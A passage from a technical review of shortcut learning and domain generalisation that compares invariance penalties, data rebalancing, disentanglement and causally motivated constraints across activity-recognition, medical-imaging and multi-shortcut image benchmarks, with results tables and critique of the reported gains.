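| Fish | −1.8 | +1.4 | With TF-C and DDG, +3.8 on new positions |
| Fishr | −2.3 | +0.3 | With DDG, +1.5 on new datasets |
| RDM | −3.5 | +0.7 | With DDG, +1.3 on new datasets |
| GroupDRO | −1.6 | +0.4 | None in either top ten |

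Most of these gains come from the methods that the penalties were combined with. On new datasets, DDG reached 69.1% with both ERM and Fishr and 69.0% with RDM, so neither penalty added anything measurable. No combination that used V-REx, CORAL, Fish or GroupDRO made the top ten, so none of them exceeded 69.0%. ERM++ was the only objective that added much to DDG, reaching 70.5%.

V-REx did better on new positions, where its combination with LFR and DDG came second overall at 51.8%. ERM combined with the same two methods was not in the top ten, so it scored at most 51.4%, and V-REx must have added about 0.4 points or more. ERM++ with the same two methods scored 52.5%.

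Some gains were larger for individual networks. For TS2Vec on new positions, TF-C pretraining gained 3.9 points with ERM and 6.4 with V-REx, so V-REx added about 2.5 points. On new datasets, the same network did 0.3 points worse with TF-C and V-REx than with plain ERM. For IMU-Transformer on new datasets, combining pretraining and DDG with CORAL, Fish or Fishr gained between 5.6 and 5.9 points, but DDG alone gained 5.7, so the penalties and the pretraining together added almost nothing.

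Napoli and Borin did not directly test whether the penalties remove shortcuts. Moving a phone from the waist to the shin changes the signal itself, and they did not add a feature whose relation to the activity reverses, so a penalty may have had little to correct in these data.

### Were the gains really super-additive?

Napoli and Borin found that combinations often did better than expected from their parts. The table shows four of the eight winning combinations, one for each network. The last column shows the gain from adding the objective to its partners. FIXED combines domain-adversarial alignment with blended examples and a wider margin between classes, and DIFEX includes a penalty on differences in features between domains.

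| Network and shift | Combination | ERM | Objective alone | Partners with ERM | All together | Gain from the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMU-Transformer, new dataset | ERM++ and DDG | 63.0 | 65.3 | 68.6 | 72.5 | 3.9 |
| CNN-PFF, new position | ERM++, DDG and LFR | 48.6 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 54.4 | 6.4 |
| ResNet-SE-5, new dataset | FIXED, DDG and TF-C | 70.8 | 70.1 | 70.9 | 73.0 | 2.1 |
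| TS2Vec, new position | DIFEX, EFD-Mix and TF-C | 49.0 | 48.3 | 55.3 | 58.5 | 3.2 |

For CNN-PFF, each method was neutral or harmful on its own, but ERM++ combined with DDG gained 5.3 points, and adding LFR raised the gain to 5.8. For TS2Vec, DIFEX lowered accuracy on its own, and combining it with TF-C lowered accuracy further, to 3.9 points below ERM. DIFEX helped only when EFD-Mix was added as well. Someone who tested the methods only one at a time would have rejected both combinations.

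Of the eight winners, five used ERM++, two used FIXED or DIFEX, and one used SDMix, which blends examples of different activities. None used V-REx, CORAL, Fish, Fishr, RDM or GroupDRO as its objective.

Napoli and Borin also averaged the ten best combinations for each network. Changing one part of the pipeline gained 0.82 points over ERM on new datasets and 1.37 on new positions. Changing two parts gained 2.52 and 2.13 points, and changing all three gained 2.31 and 2.00. In five of the eight pairs of network and shift, changing all three parts gained more than the sum of the separate gains. For IMU-Transformer on new datasets, the combinations gained 7.05 points, while the separate gains added up to 1.86. For TS2Vec on new datasets, the combinations gained 2.44 points, although the separate effects added up to a loss of 4.82.

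The way they chose these combinations exaggerates the effect. They selected the settings within each combination using training domains alone, but ranked the combinations by accuracy on the test domain. There are 19 ways to change one part, 96 ways to change two and 144 ways to change all three. Even if no change had any real effect, the ten best of 144 would look better than the ten best of 19, because a larger set has more chances of a lucky result. The interaction has the same bias, because each combination was included for doing well, but its parts did not have to do well.

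The success of ERM++ with DDG on IMU-Transformer is less likely to be luck, because the pair gained 9.5 points on new datasets and 7.7 on new positions. The interaction is smaller, at 1.5 points in one case and 0.4 in the other. Confirming it would require choosing the pair on some test domains and measuring its gain on others.

### Gains that source-only selection misses

A training run may produce a good model that selection using only source-domain data misses. Napoli and Borin compared each chosen checkpoint with the checkpoint from the same run that was most accurate on the test domain. The table gives average gains over ERM, in percentage points, for the same top ten combinations.

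| Parts of the pipeline changed | New dataset, source-only | New dataset, oracle | New position, source-only | New position, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.82 | 1.42 | 1.38 | 3.35 |
| Two | 2.53 | 3.53 | 2.14 | 6.48 |
| Three | 2.31 | 4.31 | 2.00 | 7.61 |

With all three parts changed, source-only checkpoint selection recovered about 53% of the oracle gain on new datasets and 26% on new positions. Changing a third part increased the average gain under oracle selection but slightly reduced it under source-only selection. For ResNet-SE-5 on new datasets, the combinations beat ERM by an average of 2.80 points under oracle selection but fell 1.03 points below it under source-only selection.

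Oracle selection tended to give earlier checkpoints than source-only selection, with an average for TS2Vec of about step 3,500 compared with step 4,700. Accuracy on the training domains often kept rising after accuracy on the test domain had levelled off or begun to fall, so training for longer is unlikely to close the gap. But the oracle figures are an upper limit, and nobody has shown that a rule without test data could reach them.

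### Balanced sampling before a penalty

Balancing the training data can remove the differences between domains that an invariance penalty relies on. If colour agrees with the label half the time in every domain, it no longer predicts the label, and its reliability no longer varies between domains. IRM then has no colour shortcut to correct. A penalty can help only if the balancing is incomplete or another shortcut remains.

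Wang, Saxon and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization*, developed a way to balance data without labels for the shortcut:

1. Train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few hidden variables and reconstructs the image from them. Give it the class label as well, so that the hidden variables describe features other than the class, such as colour.
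2. In each domain, estimate the probability of each class from an image's hidden variables.
3. For every image drawn into a batch, add *a* images with different labels from the same domain whose estimated probabilities are most similar.

If the matches are exact and there are m classes, a class that had probability p given the hidden variables will have probability

[a/(m − 1) + p × (m − 1 − a)/(m − 1)] / (a + 1)

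in the new batches. With *a* equal to m − 1, this is 1/m for every class, so the shortcut carries no information. A smaller *a* leaves some correlation but allows closer matches. With ten classes and *a* = 4, for example, probabilities of 90% and 80% in two domains become 18.9% and 17.8%. The gap between the domains shrinks from ten points to about one, which leaves very little for IRM to detect.

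Wang and colleagues combined this sampling with ERM, IRM, GroupDRO and CORAL. The Colored MNIST figures below are accuracies on the reversed domain, and the DomainBed figures are averages over its seven datasets under source-only selection.

| Test and type of batch | ERM | IRM | GroupDRO | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, source-only selection, ordinary | 10.0 | 10.2 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
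| Colored MNIST, source-only selection, balanced | 37.6 | 31.1 | 17.0 | 57.2 |
| Colored MNIST, oracle selection, ordinary | 28.7 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 31.1 |
| Colored MNIST, oracle selection, balanced | 38.4 | 69.7 | 44.8 | 60.5 |
| DomainBed average, ordinary | 66.6 | 65.4 | 64.8 | 67.5 |
| DomainBed average, balanced | 68.2 | 67.0 | 66.4 | 69.7 |

Under source-only selection on Colored MNIST, adding CORAL to balanced sampling gained 19.6 points, while adding IRM lost 6.5 and adding GroupDRO lost 20.6. CORAL alone had gained nothing, so CORAL and balancing gained more together than the sum of their separate gains. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two work well together because both reduce differences between domains. This cannot be the whole explanation, because CORAL does not penalise a featuriser that outputs colour alone.

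With oracle selection, adding IRM to balancing raised accuracy by 31.3 points, about the same as IRM's 29.8-point gain over ERM with ordinary batches. The gains from IRM and balancing are therefore roughly additive. But the combined result has a standard deviation of 16.5 points over three runs. With a spread that large around an average of 69.7%, at least one run must have scored above 75%, the most a network can score using shape alone, so the network in that run must have used colour in reverse.

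Wang and colleagues also used a version with ten digits and ten colours, where balancing worked much better, raising ERM's accuracy from 14.3% to 69.8% under source-only selection. Adding CORAL to balancing raised accuracy by a further 0.3 points, while adding GroupDRO lowered it by 0.5 and adding IRM lowered it by 6.0. CORAL's large gain therefore occurred where balancing had left much of the shortcut in place.

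On the DomainBed average, IRM scored 1.2 points below ERM and GroupDRO 1.8 points below, both with and without balancing. CORAL's lead over ERM grew from 0.9 to 1.5 points with balancing, but only because of Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, its lead shrank from about 1.1 points to 0.6, so the benefits of CORAL and balancing overlapped slightly there.

### Rebalancing medical images

When the shortcut is known, rebalancing is simpler. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, repeated examples from the rare combinations of label and shortcut until the two were no longer correlated. They combined this with feature disentanglement, in which half of a network's features predict the diagnosis, the other half predict the shortcut, and a penalty discourages statistical dependence between the halves.

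This penalty compares features within the pooled data, not between domains, and it needs a shortcut label for every image. Müller and Berens measured dependence with distance correlation, MMD and MINE, a neural estimate of mutual information. They also tested an adversarial method that works like DANN but removes information about the shortcut instead of the domain.

The experiments used three datasets. In the first, the network had to distinguish low from high digits, with line thickness as the shortcut. In the second, it had to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. The third consisted of retinal scans with signs of eye disease, and the shortcut was an artificial image filter. Label and shortcut agreed in 95% of the training images and disagreed in 95% of the images in the inverted test set.

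The table gives results on the inverted test as the area under the ROC curve, in percent. This is the probability that the network ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 50%.

| Method | Digits, alone | Digits, rebalanced | X-rays, alone | X-rays, rebalanced | Retina, alone | Retina, rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88 | 97 | 46 | 84 | 74 | 90 |
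| Adversarial | 96 | 96 | 64 | 72 | 93 | 92 |
| Distance correlation | 92 | 98 | 49 | 85 | 88 | 98 |
| MINE | 98 | 97 | 85 | 84 | 97 | 97 |
| MMD | 91 | 97 | 49 | 77 | 82 | 93 |

On the digits, only distance correlation improved on rebalancing alone, by one point. It also added one point on the X-rays, where the standard deviations were four to five points. On the retinal scans, all four penalties had higher averages than rebalancing alone, with distance correlation adding eight points, MINE seven, MMD three and the adversarial method two. However, rebalancing alone had a standard deviation of nine points on these scans.

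On the X-ray dataset, rebalancing raised the score by 38 points on its own and by 36 points when added to distance correlation. Müller and Berens cite the 36-point gain as evidence of a strong complementary effect, but the penalty did not make rebalancing more effective. On all three datasets, combining the two methods gained slightly less than the sum of their separate gains. This was unavoidable on the retinal scans, because adding both gains to ERM's score would give 104%.

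The penalty did change the features. Müller and Berens trained a simple classifier to recover the shortcut from the half of the features meant for the diagnosis, where 50% accuracy would mean no information remained. On the X-rays, it recovered the patient's sex with 67% accuracy after rebalancing alone and 54% after adding distance correlation. On the digits, the figures were 84% and 52%. A network can therefore keep a shortcut in its features after it stops using it to make predictions.

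MMD left the shortcut almost fully recoverable on the digits and retinal scans, even with rebalancing. Müller and Berens suspect that MMD is sensitive to how the features are distributed. A simpler reason may be that their formula compares the distributions of the two halves, so the penalty is close to zero when the halves are identical, even though they are then completely dependent on each other.

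MINE worked about equally well with and without rebalancing, but it took 501 minutes to converge on the digits, compared with three minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

### Weight averaging and CORAL

Weight averaging combines the weights from many training steps into one network. *SWAD* (2021) uses it to find a flat minimum, where small changes in the weights barely affect the loss. The paper compared CORAL against weight averaging and also tested the two together. CORAL alone beat ERM by an average of 1.2 points.

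*SWAD* reports that averaging improved CORAL, which shows what averaging adds to the penalty. Measuring what the penalty adds requires comparing CORAL plus averaging with averaging alone. The combination used CORAL's default settings without a new search, so a small gain or loss from combining them could partly reflect tuning.

CORAL's own advantage over ERM depends on how strong the ERM baseline is. In DomainBed's results, CORAL beat ERM by about 1.3 points on the five datasets not based on MNIST. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues used the same five datasets and a ResNet-50, but their ERM baseline was about 4.5 points more accurate than DomainBed's. CORAL scored 67.3% and ERM 67.8%, a difference within the standard errors, so better training had evidently removed CORAL's advantage.

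Weight averaging does not always help either. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that adding SWAD, a weight-averaging method, to their contest entry lowered accuracy by 2.41 points, a larger drop than adding CORAL caused.

### Richer features and a new last layer

A network may learn the shortcut during the warm-up that IRMv1 needs. To get around this, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou proposed first building a network with a wide range of predictive features, then applying the penalty. Training with the penalty then involves selecting among existing features, which should be easier than discovering shape while suppressing colour.

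Starting with useful features does not guarantee that a penalty will make a network more invariant. When Chen, Zhou and colleagues began with a network that had learned shape from greyscale digits, training it with fixed-weight IRMX made it less invariant. Self-supervised pretraining also learns features before the penalty is applied. In the activity-recognition experiments, adding V-REx to TF-C pretraining gave a 2.5-point gain, which fits the idea that learning features first can help, but the result comes from one network and one kind of shift.

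ERM++ is also designed to preserve good features, partly by training the classifier before changing the rest of the network. Napoli and Borin included it among their 13 objectives, using it in place of V-REx or CORAL rather than alongside them. Their results show that ERM++ often worked better with DDG, but not what adding a penalty to ERM++ would do. Training the classifier first is not enough to explain ERM++'s success. On OfficeHome with a ResNet-50, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues found that this step alone added only 0.22 points to ERM and 0.07 to Mixout.

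Another defence is to retrain the last layer on a small balanced set, where the shortcut does not help predict the label, as in deep feature reweighting. This works only if the featuriser has learned the invariant feature. Retraining replaces the old classifier, so an earlier penalty can help only by improving the features. It could do so by strengthening the shape feature, but it could also do harm by removing features that the new classifier needs.

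The new last layer can instead be trained with IRM, as Grunenwald and colleagues did with a frozen language model. IRM requires training domains that differ in how reliable the shortcut is, whereas building a balanced set usually requires labels for the shortcut.

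## Do the defences hold when the data contain several shortcuts?

Most defences work only against the shortcuts they cover. A network that can no longer use one shortcut still lowers its loss by using another, and removing the first can make the second more harmful. Experiments with a single shortcut, such as colour in Colored MNIST, cannot show this effect.

Suppose a network has to tell city cars from country vehicles. The vehicle's shape points to the right class 90% of the time, and two shortcuts, the background and a nearby object, each do so 95% of the time. Within each class, the three features are independent. The best classifier adds up their log-odds, which are ln(0.90/0.10) ≈ 2.2 for shape and ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 for each shortcut, with a minus sign when a feature points to the wrong class. The table gives the total for vehicles whose shape points to the right class. The classifier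 is right when the total is positive.

| Misleading shortcuts | Both shortcuts available | Object removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8.1 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Background only | 2.2 | −0.7 | 2.2 |
| Object only | 2.2 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Both | −3.7 | −0.7 | 2.2 |

Removing the object makes the classifier wrong on vehicles with a misleading background, even though it gives the background no more weight than before. The object used to offset the background, and the vehicle's shape alone is too weak to do so.

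*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) derives this additive rule for linear classifiers and proves that removing a further shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, even when it lowers accuracy in other groups. Removing every shortcut is not always necessary. If shape were right 96% of the time, it would count for 3.2, more than 2.9, so removing either shortcut would be enough. Alavi discloses that AI tools helped to formulate the claims and draft the proofs, but tests on neural networks mostly agreed with the claims. On Waterbirds images with an added watermark, randomising the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading.

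### Two shortcuts in UrbanCars

The car example is modelled on UrbanCars, a dataset that Li, Evtimov and colleagues introduced in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023). They pasted cars onto city or country scenes and added a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the car's class in 95% of training images, independently of each other, so both fail to match in only 0.25%.

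They compared ERM with four methods that use shortcut labels: GroupDRO, deep feature reweighting, domain-independent training (which trains a separate classifier for each value of the shortcut) and subsampling (which discards images until all groups are the same size). The table gives percentage accuracy on the training mix of images and how many points accuracy drops when the shortcuts are misleading, with gains shown as negative drops.

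| Method | Shortcuts labelled | Accuracy on training mix | Drop, background misleads | Drop, object misleads | Drop, both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| GroupDRO | Both | 91.6 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| | Background | 96.0 | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| | Object | 95.7 | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Domain-independent | Both | 89.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| | Background | 94.7 | −2.2 | 27.0 | 25.2 |
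| | Object | 94.2 | 36.1 | −2.8 | 35.8 |
| Subsampling | Both | 71.1 | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| | Background | 92.6 | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| | Object | 93.1 | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Deep feature reweighting | Both | 89.7 | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
| | Background | 97.4 | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| | Object | 97.4 | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |

In all eight cases where a method had labels for only one shortcut, the other shortcut hurt accuracy more than it did under ERM. But accuracy on images where both shortcuts mislead rose in all eight, which fits Alavi's result. Reporting only worst-group accuracy would therefore show an improvement and miss the harm to another group.

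Labels for both shortcuts solved most of the problem, but subsampling then has to shrink every group to the size of the smallest. This leaves 1% of the training set, compared with 10% when subsampling balances one shortcut, and probably explains its low accuracy of 71.1%.

Li and colleagues did not test IRM or V-REx. The closest method they tried was EIIL, which infers domains from a reference model, and its results depended on when they stopped training that model. After one epoch, ERM's predictions matched the background 83% of the time and the object 61%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. With the one-epoch model, EIIL cut the background drop to 4.2 points but raised the object drop to 24.7. With the two-epoch model, the background drop was 21.5 points and the object drop was 6.8. Just Train Twice showed the same reversal. A reference model cannot expose all the shortcuts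 at once if the network learns them at different times.

### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet that nobody had added deliberately. Many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, but none of the carton photographs in the validation set do. The researchers built ImageNet-W by adding a similar watermark to every validation image. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average drop over a wide range of models was 10.7 points. CLIP, a model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images, also became more likely to recognise cartons when the watermark was present.

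Li and colleagues then retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on images altered to counter one shortcut at a time. Adding watermarks at random cut the accuracy drop caused by watermarks from 25.4 points to 5.8. Changing the texture of images left that drop at 25.9, and the watermark's boost to carton accuracy grew from 30 points to 36. They count this as amplification, but ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the increase is only three images. UrbanCars provides much stronger evidence that reducing reliance on one shortcut increases reliance on another.

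### The last-layer ensemble

Training one classifier on all the altered images can fail if the alterations conflict. Changing the texture of a photograph, for example, can leave its watermark more conspicuous. Li and colleagues therefore give each alteration its own last layer:

1. Create one kind of altered image for each known shortcut, and keep the unaltered images as a further kind.
2. Pass all the images through a shared featuriser, and train a separate last layer on each kind.
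3. Train another layer to recognise which kind an image belongs to.
4. At test time, weight the outputs of the last layers by how likely each kind is.

On UrbanCars, the ensemble had 96.7% accuracy on the training mix. Accuracy fell by 2.1 points when the background was misleading, 2.7 when the object was, and 5.9 when both were. The next table gives the drops on ImageNet, including those for two simplified versions of the ensemble, which show what each part contributes.

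| Method | Watermark added | Texture changed | Background changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 25.4 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| All alterations, one last layer | 6.7 | 66.8 | 5.1 |
| Several last layers, equal weights | 17.8 | 66.5 | 4.8 |
| Full ensemble | 6.2 | 61.0 | 3.8 |

The altered images account for nearly all the gain on watermarks, while the ensemble mainly helps with texture and background. The method needs no label for each image, but the user must know every shortcut and be able to alter it. Some of the tests also change images in much the same way as the training alterations do, which favours the method. A watermark in an unfamiliar position or an unforeseen third shortcut would be harder for it to handle.

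### Seven labelled shortcuts

Labels for every shortcut may not help if there are too many combinations. *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021) introduced Biased MNIST, in which a digit appears in one cell of a three-by-three grid. The images vary in seven properties, including the digit's colour and position, the background colour and the shapes in the other cells. Each property takes a value typical of the digit in 70% of training images, but none of them predicts the digit in the test set.

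With one property labelled at a time, average test accuracy was 42.0% for ordinary training, 38.7% for IRMv1 and 27.2% for GroupDRO. GroupDRO relied less on the labelled property but still relied on the others. Even with all seven properties labelled, every method that used the labels was still less accurate than ordinary training. Learning from Failure, which uses no shortcut labels, reached 56.6%.

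The number of groups is one likely reason. Seven properties with ten values each have ten million combinations, but MNIST has only 60,000 training images. Most groups are therefore empty and many of the rest contain a single image, so GroupDRO's worst group may consist of a single badly written digit.

The result is weaker evidence about IRM, because Shrestha and colleagues used the groups as its domains. Each group contains only one digit, so comparing the groups cannot show whether a feature predicts digits equally well in every domain. Their test on questions about photographs also suggests that the division into domains matters. In single runs, IRMv1 scored 47.2% with two groups and 33.8% with 133,328 groups, compared with 44.8% for ordinary training.

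### Finding the shortcuts that matter

One way to limit the number of groups is to discard labels that have no bearing on the shortcut problem. A hospital may record a patient's age, sex, diet and camera type, but an eye scan may reveal only some of these. Zheng and Makar, in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal* (2022), keep a recorded attribute only if it passes two statistical tests:

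- The attribute is related to the diagnosis, given all the other attributes.
- The image contains information about the attribute, given the diagnosis and all the other attributes.

The second test has little power on raw images because they have too many dimensions, so Zheng and Makar train a network to predict the attributes from the image and run the test on its predictions. They then reweight the data so that the diagnosis is unrelated to the attributes they kept, and penalise statistical dependence between those attributes and the network's features.

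One method identifies which attributes are shortcuts before reweighting the data. It was tested on a version of Waterbirds with two shortcuts, the background and black patches imitating camera faults, and ten other attributes that affected the label but not the image. The method identified exactly the two shortcuts in all ten simulations, while tests on the raw images did so in only one. With two binary attributes, the reweighting has to cover eight combinations of attributes and label, compared with 8,192 for all twelve. The resulting model did better than one that used all twelve attributes when the shortcuts' correlations with the label were reversed.

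This reduces the need for data but does not remove it. Reweighting cannot create a combination that never occurs in the training data, and the tests can only detect shortcuts that someone has recorded.

### Two and three confounders in chest X-rays

*MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, November 2025) extends an earlier method from one shortcut to several. The network divides its features into one part for the diagnosis and one for each confounder (here, a patient characteristic that may act as a shortcut). A penalty reduces the mutual information between the diagnosis part and all the others together, so the method needs only one penalty weight, however many confounders there are.

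The task was to detect fluid around the lungs. In one experiment, sex and age each matched the diagnosis in 90% of training images. In another, only sex had an artificially strong link to the diagnosis, while age and other lung diseases kept their natural distributions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Two, as in training | Two, reversed | Two, balanced | Three, as in training | Three, reversed | Three, balanced |
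|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 82.6 | 42.6 | 64.0 | 85.4 | 57.4 | 71.5 |
| Rebalancing | 77.7 | 70.3 | 76.4 | 74.2 | 69.4 | 71.4 |
| Distance correlation | 87.8 | 42.2 | 69.0 | 87.0 | 54.9 | 70.9 |
| Earlier method, one confounder at a time | 87.2 | 51.0 | 71.4 | – | – | – |
| MIMM-X | 86.3 | 70.4 | 76.5 | 81.7 | 70.2 | 72.9 |

The earlier method failed on the reversed data because each of its models could still use the confounder it did not penalise. MIMM-X did much better, but rebalancing came within a point of it on that data in both experiments. MIMM-X was about eight points more accurate than rebalancing on data that resembled the training set. Fay and colleagues do not report how much the results varied between runs, so the smaller differences may be chance. They also did not combine MIMM-X with rebalancing, although Müller and Berens had found rebalancing useful alongside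 other disentanglement penalties.

On brain scans, with sex and data source as confounders, MIMM-X reached 82.8% accuracy on reversed data and rebalancing reached 81.9%, but rebalancing was almost five points more accurate on balanced data. MIMM-X also depended on a rule that adjusts the weights of its losses during training. Without this rule, its accuracy on reversed data fell to 33.2%. Like most of the methods above, MIMM-X requires the user to name the confounders in advance.

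### Why one penalty may not suit every shortcut

IRM and V-REx can act on several shortcuts at once, but only on those whose reliability differs between the training domains. Labelling every shortcut would not be enough to choose a penalty, because the right one depends on each shortcut's causal origin. Veitch and colleagues showed this for a single shortcut, and Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) extend the argument to several shortcuts in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*.

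In one example of this conflict, half of a shop's product reviews are good and half are cheerful, independently of each other. Quality makes readers vote a review helpful, while the type of product affects both the review's tone and its votes. Readers find 90% of good cheerful reviews helpful, 60% of good gloomy ones, 40% of poor cheerful ones and 10% of poor gloomy ones. The shop then puts a badge on 90% of helpful reviews and 10% of the others. Tone and badge are shortcuts, and quality is the feature we want.

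| Share of good reviews (%) | With badge | Without badge | Cheerful | Gloomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among all reviews | 70 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Among helpful reviews | 75 | 75 | 69 | 86 |

A penalty that requires features to be independent of a shortcut overall allows the network to use quality when applied to tone, but discourages it from using quality when applied to the badge. A penalty that requires independence within each class does the opposite. Applying either penalty to both shortcuts therefore discourages the network from using quality.

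Kaur and colleagues consider four relations between a shortcut and the label: the two are unrelated, the label causes the shortcut, they share a common cause, or sample selection links them. They prove that no single independence condition is right for all four. Independence within each class is right for all but the common cause if the invariant features have the same distribution in every domain. If that distribution changes, independence must be required within each class in each domain. A fixed penalty can therefore suit a dataset with several shortcuts, as long as none shares a hidden cause with the label.

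### Choosing the constraint from the causal graph

Kaur and colleagues' method, causally adaptive constraint minimisation (CACM), requires the user to specify which kind of relation each attribute has to the label. For each attribute, it looks up the corresponding condition, measures violations with MMD, and adds a penalty to the ordinary loss.

Each test used one attribute that the label causes and one that is unrelated to the label but changes in the test domain. These were colour and rotation for digits, lighting and camera angle for photographs of toys, and background and weather for birds. The table gives accuracy in percent, with worst-group accuracy for the birds.

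| Method | Digits, colour | Digits, rotation | Digits, both | Toys, both | Birds, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9 | 61.9 | 25.2 | 64.0 | 37.0 |
| IRM | 50.0 | 61.2 | 39.6 | 61.7 | 37.7 |
| V-REx | 30.3 | 62.1 | 23.3 | 62.5 | 38.1 |
| CORAL | 28.5 | 62.5 | 23.5 | 62.9 | 54.1 |
| Class-conditional MMD | 29.4 | 62.3 | 32.2 | 61.0 | 52.3 |
| CACM | 70.4 | 62.4 | 54.1 | 69.6 | 70.5 |

CACM scored highest whenever both attributes shifted, but its 54.1% on the digits is only four points above chance. All the methods benefited from oracle selection. This may also explain IRM's 50.0% on colour, because the selection could have picked a network that ignores the image, which would score the same.

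CACM also used attribute labels, such as the colour of each digit, whereas the domain-based penalties compared only domains, so some of its lead may come from better information. A test on the toys in which only the lighting shifted separates the effect of the labels from that of the constraint, because every constraint used the same lighting labels. ERM scored 65.5%. Requiring features to be independent of lighting overall, which is the wrong condition here, gave 72.7%, and requiring independence within each class and domain, the correct condition, gave 85.4%. The labels helped even with the wrong constraint, but the right one added almost 13 points. With the wrong constraint, accuracy also fell below 40% at large penalty weights. When both attributes shifted, swapping their roles lowered CACM's accuracy from 69.6% to 65.1%, about a point above ERM.

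These experiments do not test the theory's central conflict. Independence within each class and domain is a valid condition both for an attribute the label causes and for one unrelated to the label, so one kind of constraint could have handled both. A test with both a badge and a tone, as in the review example, would be harder.

If the data fit one of the standard patterns, CACM needs only the kind of relation each attribute has to the label, not the full causal graph. A statistical test can show whether an attribute is related to the label at all. The user can tell the other three kinds apart from data alone only under special conditions, such as when every attribute is recorded and all the related ones are of the same kind. Otherwise the user has to know how the data arose, which Kaur and colleagues argue is often feasible. For instance, the makers of Waterbirds chose each background to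 match the bird, so the label causes the background. For online comments, Kaur and colleagues judge that toxicity and mentions of demographic groups share a common cause.

Confusing a shortcut that the label causes with one that arose through selection would be harmless, because both require independence within classes. Overlooking a common cause, however, leads to the wrong penalty. An unrecorded attribute gets no penalty, and Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot remove its influence.
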